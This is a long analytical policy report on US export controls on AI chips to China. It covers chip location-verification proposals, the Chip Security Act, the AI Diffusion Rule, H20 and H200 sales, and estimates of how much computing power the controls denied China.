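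The result is only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A server in Hanoi that allowed 3 milliseconds for a reply would accept chips up to 300 kilometres away, including in part of southern China. Servers in several directions would narrow the area. Ordinary internet traffic also takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. Investigators would have to follow it up.

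An owner can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, but this cannot make the chip look closer. A fast private line can help a smuggler if the time limit is loose. If the server in Johor allowed 40 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a chip in Shenzhen with a direct enough connection could pass. More landmark servers near likely diversion routes would allow tighter limits. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key or took over a landmark server could defeat the test altogether.

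The test also works only after the owner installs the chip and connects it to a network. It would miss a diversion in transit, and a smuggler could keep the chip from responding. A failure to respond is therefore useful evidence only if BIS knows which chips should be responding and has people to investigate those that don't.

Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100. Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, but Huang told senators a year later that it was meant to help. Nvidia introduced the software as opt-in, so smugglers are unlikely to use it.

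### Objections and the Chip Security Act

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill that would require tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the remark, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The prototype supports Foster's claim that tracking is feasible, but it does not show how well tracking would resist a determined smuggler.

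Cost is a weak objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Those amounts are trivial for Nvidia, though chip owners would also spend time dealing with false alarms.

Security and privacy are more serious concerns. Any new function that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, and a poorly protected one could expose a data centre's computers. Limiting the function to the challenge and reply reduces this risk but does not remove it. The test does not need to read a customer's data or models. A register of every chip's owner and location would be more sensitive, because thieves and foreign intelligence services would also want it.

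Some buyers fear that a chip that reports its location could also contain a remote shutoff. In 2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Location checks do not require a shutoff, and the two technologies are at different stages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) found no working prototypes of chips that measure and limit their own computing, and cites an estimate that developing and widely deploying such controls would take five and a half to eight years. But buyers still have to trust that a future firmware update will not add other functions. Letting independent experts inspect the code would reassure them more than a promise from Nvidia or the US government.

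American companies could lose sales if buyers stop trusting their chips. Huawei's small output limits that risk for now, but the risk will rise if Chinese output grows, so it would be sensible to keep the checks narrow and their design open to inspection.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 8 December the House's defence bill contained all three measures, and Congress was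 on track to pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI (*House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

The version that the committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Commerce could choose location signals, site inspections or statements from companies, so the bill would not necessarily require delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the long deadlines. It also criticises the word "periodic" in the inspection option, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The option of company statements is a bigger weakness, because a smuggler could comply by signing another form.

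## What happened when Washington changed course?

In less than two years, the US government announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and shelved it, stopped sales of the H20 to China and allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Chinese companies bought few of either chip after Washington allowed the sales, largely because Beijing discouraged or blocked the purchases. By the end of November 2026, BIS had repealed the worldwide system and Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200.

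### A quota for most of the world

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Until then, an exporter could send any number of AI chips to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Poland without a licence. The new rule would have required one almost everywhere, on terms that varied by country.

| Group | Members | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
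| Close allies | 18 countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle group | About 150 countries | Licences normally approved up to a national cap, then refused |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | Presumption of denial, as before |

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States. Rhodium Group points out that chips too weak for the control list, such as the H20, did not count against the cap. Small orders did not count either, and a company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

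Large data centre operators could avoid the caps by applying for approved status, under terms set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An American or allied company could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half in the United States. A company from the middle group could get a separate allowance in a particular country if it made security commitments and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

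The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, but models with published weights were exempt. BIS would also have presumed that some rentals of computing power led to an illegal export of weights. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing away toaster where AI controls are now and may be heading*, that would have restricted renting to Chinese AI developers. Shelving the rule appeared to reopen that gap in the controls, which BIS did not close until the data-centre control of November 2026.

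### For and against the caps

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the AI Diffusion Rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Officials also wanted to stop chips reaching China through third countries, a concern that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes as central to their reasoning. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, adds a third aim, which was to give countries that wanted more chips a reason to adopt American security standards.

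Unlike the controls BIS enforced, a quota has the advantage of not depending on what the seller knows. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents in two years, nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a middle-group country. Under that rule, BIS could have refused most of those sales on quantity alone, without anyone having to prove where the servers were going.

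The small-order exemption would have weakened the national cap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies and have each one order up to the exemption's limit. Thirty shells could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year cap. They proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 chips.

Allies objected mostly to how the rule grouped countries. The middle group included Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, and India had the same cap as Iceland. An Nvidia source told The National (2025) that the limits would hamper work unrelated to frontier AI, such as health care and scientific research, in friendly countries like the United Arab Emirates. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that the US government would create an artificial scarcity of chips in about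 150 countries and then choose a few American companies to distribute them.

The numbers support that criticism. An approved cloud company with a million AI chips could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the cap for all unapproved buyers there combined. The claim of scarcity is weaker for most countries, since few had data centres with anywhere near 50,000 H100s. Scarcity was a real problem for India and for the few countries that were building quickly.

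### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide regime, controls aimed at smuggling hotspots, and deals with individual governments.

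The administration began with deals, and President Trump announced a large AI data centre project in the United Arab Emirates that same month. But the Commerce Department did not approve major chip exports to Emirati and Saudi companies until November. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted such delays because BIS and the State Department have too few staff to negotiate with dozens of countries.

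The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, which caused confusion over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and over the foundry checks.

The repeal of 19 November 2026 removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, and it continued to apply the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide. It replaced quotas with the licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in 2025 that controls on a few hotspots would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America, and force BIS to keep adding countries. Brazil's inclusion fits that warning, but it reflects BIS's judgement of risk and is not evidence of a smuggling route.

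### The H20: stopped in April, allowed in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia could not easily sell the chip to anyone else and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications.

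Hardly any money changed hands, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior Chinese officials and hardened their position. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to 26 October 2025, and a 15% share of that is $7.5 million.

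Nvidia lost far more from the three-month halt than it earned from the reversal. The halt also gave Chinese buyers a practical reason to look for other suppliers. A company that wants to build its software around a supplier's chips needs to know it can buy more of them next year, and Washington had just shown that it could not guarantee this.

### What the H200 rule required

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It offered case-by-case review to applications that met several conditions:

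- **Performance.** The chip's TPP has to be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- **Volume.** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since the product's launch.
- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers would otherwise get.
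- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory has to check a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- **Buyers.** The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on its own customers, and certify that the chips are not for military use.

The H200 is about a quarter below both performance limits. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit with AMD's MI325X in mind, since that chip's advertised speed works out to a TPP of about 20,900. BIS had finally included memory bandwidth, but only as a condition for lenient review, not in the definition of a restricted chip.

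The volume limit, which capped a chip's sales to China at half its American sales, was the cleverest part of the design. It removed Nvidia's incentive to design another chip only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales could not be sold to China at all. But the limit was generous for established products, because it counted every unit sold in the United States since launch.

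Other conditions were much harder to check. When TSMC is running at full capacity, almost any new H200 takes the place of another advanced chip, so an exporter could honestly certify the supply condition only for existing stock or spare capacity. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass models trained on the chips to any undisclosed party without BIS's permission. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of such a model, as Alibaba often does with its own models. BIS has few ways to find out which chips a developer in China used to train a model.

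In November 2026 The Information reported that BIS staff had been pressed to speed up approvals. If the report is right, the safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. Exporters supply most of the evidence, and case-by-case review protects very little if officials do not have time to question the applications.

### Collecting 25%

The government replaced the revenue share on H20 sales with an import duty on the H200. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, but the lenient policy covered only exports from the United States, so an H200 had to enter the United States for testing before it could go to China. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, imposed a 25% duty on these imports from the day the licensing rule took effect.

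The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the duty as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules that out. The duty is therefore very close to an export tax, but the government collects it on import, the only point at which it can legally tax the goods.

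A quarter on top of the price probably did not put off many buyers, because smuggled chips usually carried a larger mark-up.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold nothing under the new policy. Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The buyers also needed Beijing's permission to import the chips.

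Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the American rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' purchases outside China. Hong Kong was one place that could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

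In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

Those figures do not fit together well. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s, which is consistent with several deliveries of 10,000, but the estimated 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of those as sold, or the estimate may be much too high. If the estimate is right, the chips in storage had nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

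Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on the same day that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are an obvious reason, but the timing was also political. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over allegations about his private life, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese business. BIS had released its remote-access rule days before the announcement. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

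### Should America sell China its older chips?

Huang had argued for years that it should. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recounts. Spelled out, the case for selling has five premises:

1. Chinese companies want American chips, and Beijing will let them buy.
2. Developers who use those chips keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, so Huawei loses customers and programmers.
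3. Huawei then improves more slowly, and China continues to depend on American suppliers.
4. Nvidia spends part of the revenue on research that it could not otherwise afford.
5. These gains outweigh the value to China of the extra computing power, because the chips are old.

The case against selling has four:

1. Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips and memory to meet demand.
2. Huawei sells everything it can make, so an imported chip adds to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese one.
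3. Chinese companies use the extra computing power to train better models and serve more people, and the military gets some of the benefit.
4. Beijing will support Huawei whatever Nvidia sells, so the sales do not create lasting dependence.

The main disagreement is over whether American chips sold to China replace Huawei chips or add to them. During a shortage they mostly add, because they go to customers Huawei could not have supplied that year. Once Huawei can fill every order, Nvidia's sales would take business from it. Selling therefore adds most to China's computing power while Huawei is short of memory, and could do most to hold Huawei back later, when China needs imports less.

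The assumption about Beijing got the most direct test, and it proved wrong for both chips. Chinese companies wanted to buy, and those that got permission took their 10,000 chips, but their government was willing to leave them short of chips. Supporters of sales can fairly reply that Beijing would not block American chips unless it thought they would hurt Huawei. That is some of the best evidence for their view of how dependence works, but it also suggests that Beijing will not let the dependence develop.

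The policy also did not pay for much research. The $2.4 billion it brought in was less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2025, and the company has grown since. Unrestricted sales to China would bring in far more, so this result does not show how much research they would fund.

The H200 is well behind Nvidia's current chips, but it has about a third more processing performance than Huawei's Ascend 910C and can read its memory 50% faster. If Beijing had released all 600,000, China's computing power would have grown substantially within a year, as opponents feared. Beijing did not release them all, so there is little evidence about either the military risk or the effect on Chinese models. American conditions had little to do with the shortfall, since Washington had already approved the buyers.

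The supposed effect on software is also untested, because it would take years of steady supply to show whether access to the chips keeps developers on Nvidia's platform. Washington changed its terms three times between April 2025 and January 2026, which is unlikely to persuade developers to depend on Nvidia. Beijing turned away most of the H200s even while Huawei was running out of foreign memory. It will have even less reason to accept them when Chinese factories can make more chips of their own.

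## How much computing power did the controls deny China?

At the end of 2025, the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, provided about 9% of the world's AI computing power. Chips rented abroad raised the share available to Chinese companies to about 14%. The United States had about 75%. The controls on chip sales probably explain between a tenth and two-fifths of the gap between the two countries. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips if they had been free to buy them.

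### What an H100-equivalent measures

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second, without the speedup from skipping zeros, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. For a chip that does not support 8-bit arithmetic, the conversion uses 16-bit speeds instead. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 and a B200 as about 2.5.

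This measure is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but it ignores memory and the links between chips. It counts the H20 as less than a sixth of an H100, although the H20 can generate text faster for a few users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for running models that includes memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on the new index, while 8-bit computing power alone grew 2.6 times.

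The choice of unit can change the conclusion. In 2025, three Chinese companies had orders for more than $16 billion worth of H20s, or 1.3 million chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called the order over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That is true by number of chips, but the order comes to about 195,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one Colossus. Counting chips makes some sense if the buyers wanted to run models, but very little if they wanted to train them.

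H100-equivalents also ignore software and reliability, so they probably overstate the performance of Chinese chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% based on specifications. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The totals below include every chip sold, even those that have since burned out.

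### Adding up China's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure covers chips they bought legally and Huawei's own. Smuggled chips add roughly 3 percentage points, bringing the Chinese share to a little over 8%. Including them doesn't change the world total, because Epoch AI had already counted them as sales to other buyers. Given the 90% interval for smuggling, the Chinese share could be from about 6.5% to 13%.

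Even this leaves out some chips, because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks only five designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. ChinaTalk counted nine more Chinese designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, which together had sold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Including their chips brings the share inside China to about 9%.

ChinaTalk built its own total from the bottom up. The last column compares each source with the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

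| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 4.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the Chinese-designed chips. TSMC made many of the dies inside them and Korean companies made most of the memory, so the number is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could produce on their own.

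The H20 was China's largest legal AI chip import. China bought about 1.5 million of them, with the combined computing power of 224,000 H100s. The A800 and H800 together added the equivalent of another 155,000 H100s.

In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips and also reached 2.8 million, though it quotes the supply-side count as 2.7 million. It estimated that answering users' questions, ranking videos, surveillance and similar work kept 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Assuming that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, that work requires 431,000, and training adds 128,000, for a total of 559,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China had ever bought were in use at any given moment, and divided the total by that share.

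This calculation seems to count idle time twice, because the 431,000 and the 128,000 already include chips that are waiting for work. If 20% is the share of all chips busy at any moment, only the busy chips should be divided by 20%. There are 237,000 of those, plus an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million. The two authors did not share their results until they had finished, but their estimates probably agree by luck.

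A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If officials counted 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. If they counted 8-bit operations, it is only about 800,000.

The newest figures come from Epoch AI, which used customs records to trace advanced AI chips from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all of them, to their destination countries. It found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. China's share of the number of chips was higher, at 18%, because many of its chips were weak, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing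 power rose to 78%.

These numbers differ mostly because they count different things. An H100 in Malaysia that belongs to an American company and serves ByteDance is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts US computing power at nine times China's, which matches shares of 75% and a little over 8%. Epoch AI's customs figures give a ratio of about seven to one. None of these ratios includes rented chips in China's total.

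### Huawei against Nvidia

In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, Huawei's 910C, down from about ten times in 2018. But the 910C's 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, is slower, at about half the speed of an H100. Huawei replaced the 910C's two 665-square-millimetre dies with two of about 400, probably to improve yields now that it depends on SMIC.

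In 8-bit calculations, Nvidia's B200 went from being about three times as fast as Huawei's best chip to five times as fast. In 4-bit calculations, which newer Nvidia chips handle especially well, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth and would cost about half as much if it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, Huawei's customers may therefore get as much for their money as Nvidia's.

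Huawei can also connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. In those larger systems, distant chips share connections, so performance depends heavily on whether the software can keep related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

Total computing power depends on how many chips are made as well as how fast each one is. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire projected Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's under two sets of assumptions, median and high. The median share for 2026 below is half the high share because McGuire assumed half as many chips.

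| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Share | Huawei chips, high case | Share | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | under 3% | 800,000 | 5% | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | about 2% | 2 million | 4% | 6.75 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 1% | 4 million | 2% | 10.1 million |

The often-quoted decline in Huawei's output of computing power, from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, is the high case, which McGuire considered very aggressive. The high case was the better guess for 2025, since Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips that year. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, halfway between the high and low cases. Those chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

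David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, says that Chinese chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports Huawei's opposite claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American limits. The output figures support Feith's claim that the gap is widening. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing power of Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. It has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI could attribute to Chinese owners at the end of 2025.

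### The forecast to 2031

Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. On the same basis, its output in 2026 would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's, so Epoch AI is forecasting that this share will double. The 4% figure for 2026 is higher because it also includes chips with stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes.

The gap comes mainly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 chip performance matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its better chips get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of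 arithmetic, Huawei's share is higher, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

The forecast assumes that Chinese memory makers expand as planned, that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that Nvidia continues to get about half of the world's HBM. Even if all of these assumptions are wrong by a good deal, Huawei would still produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and still leave Huawei at 11% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

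Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack two layers of processor, a technique it calls "LogicFolding". It plans to use this first in phone chips and then in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031, it plans to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

Stacking two large dies is hard because both have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About half of the stacked phone chips would then work, but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing each die before bonding it, and the machines for bonding tested dies are not under export control, but it would still have to throw away about seven in eight large dies.

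### What China would have bought

At the end of 2025 the United States had about 15 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million (using Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling), a gap of 13 million. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. China's computing power was also about a seventh of America's, so on the face of it Chinese companies got roughly as much computing power for their money as American ones did.

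But the controls also raised the price China paid for computing power. It spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought 600,000 as H200s, or about a million at the price of the servers in the Supermicro case. Buyers of smuggled chips paid a mark-up of 50% to 100%, and without it they could have bought another 330,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents for the same money. Together, these estimates suggest that the chip controls denied China 0.7 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, even if its companies would have spent no more without the controls.

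McGuire argues that Chinese companies would have spent much more without the controls, and that they invest so little because they cannot get the chips to fill new data centres. Good evidence supports this. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China and, according to Blablová and Rahman, had 90% of the Chinese market. Companies placed the $16 billion of H20 orders even though the chip has only 15% of the H100's speed. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

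On generous assumptions, the controls would have denied China at most 2.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips. Google's chips account for about 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's for 0.7 million, which leaves at most about 15 million for Nvidia. If China had obtained a quarter of those without the controls, it would have had 3.8 million. It had about 1.1 million, including smuggled chips.

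That is probably too high. Nvidia's revenue before 2022 included many sales of gaming cards. China's old share also dates from before ChatGPT, and it would probably have fallen anyway as American companies began buying chips on today's scale. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, which gives investors less reason to pay for enormous data centres. And if ChinaTalk is right that four-fifths of China's chips are idle at any moment, the shortage cannot be as severe as DeepSeek's chief executive suggests, at least for ordinary work.

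Supply was limited too. IFP points out that making chips for China can use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. China would therefore have had to outbid them, and might not have got a quarter of the supply at any reasonable price. But a chip denied to China often went to an American company, which widened the gap by raising the American total as well as lowering the Chinese one. If every extra Chinese chip had come out of the American total, the gap of 13 million would have been smaller by 1.4 to 2.8 million with unchanged Chinese spending, and by 5.4 million at the upper limit. The range of a tenth to two-fifths comes from these figures.

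### Machines, memory and Beijing

These figures cover only the controls on finished chips. The equipment and memory controls had less effect before 2026, because Huawei was still using TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory. If SMIC made as many dies in 2025 as Patel and colleagues expected, the memory shortage deprived Huawei of around 400,000 H100-equivalents that year. US officials thought SMIC made far fewer, which would make the loss smaller.

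The effect of losing EUV machines is harder to quantify. The TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and SMIC's best fits 113 million. This factor of two is a fair measure of the direct handicap, and smaller dies, weaker packaging and differences in design account for the rest of the gap between the chips. If AI Frontiers is right about how far SMIC would have got with EUV, SMIC would also have made many more chips. That is a guess, but those extra chips would matter more than anything in the calculations above.

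Beijing has caused part of the shortfall since mid-2025. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July because Washington had halted sales, Geopolitechs reports, but Beijing's pressure on buyers caused most of the weakness in sales after that. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would have raised the computing power inside China by almost a third from its level at the end of 2025.

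McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing held most of those back too. McGuire had also warned that Nvidia might send China 3 million H200s in 2026, more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. That figure now looks far too high, mainly because Beijing has held back the chips.

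Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger than the world's stock at the end of 2025. A fifth of that output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. At $40,000 for a B300, the chips alone would cost China $50 billion to $75 billion. Chinese companies have never spent close to that on Nvidia's chips in a year, and because of the controls, no one knows whether they would.

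## Did scarce computing power slow Chinese AI?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. A shortage of chips probably explains part of that lag. Nobody can say how much, because Chinese developers also learned from American models, rented American chips and trained on hardware bought before the rules tightened. Chinese companies have also rationed services, which is clearer evidence of the shortage.

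### What a company gives up first

An AI developer needs chips for the training run that produces a new model, for the smaller experiments used to decide how to train it, and for answering users after its release. The training run can be a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If the chips work at 40% of their peak speed, 2,000 H800s can do that in about 50 days. Those 2,000 chips have roughly a thousandth of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, so even a severe national shortage would not have prevented the training run.

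The largest American runs are much harder to match. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations, though it labels the figure speculative. At the same 40% utilization, a run that size would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s and four years on 10,000.

But benchmark scores depend only loosely on the size of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took less than a hundredth as many operations as training Grok 4, which was released four months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored only slightly lower on Epoch's index of general ability.

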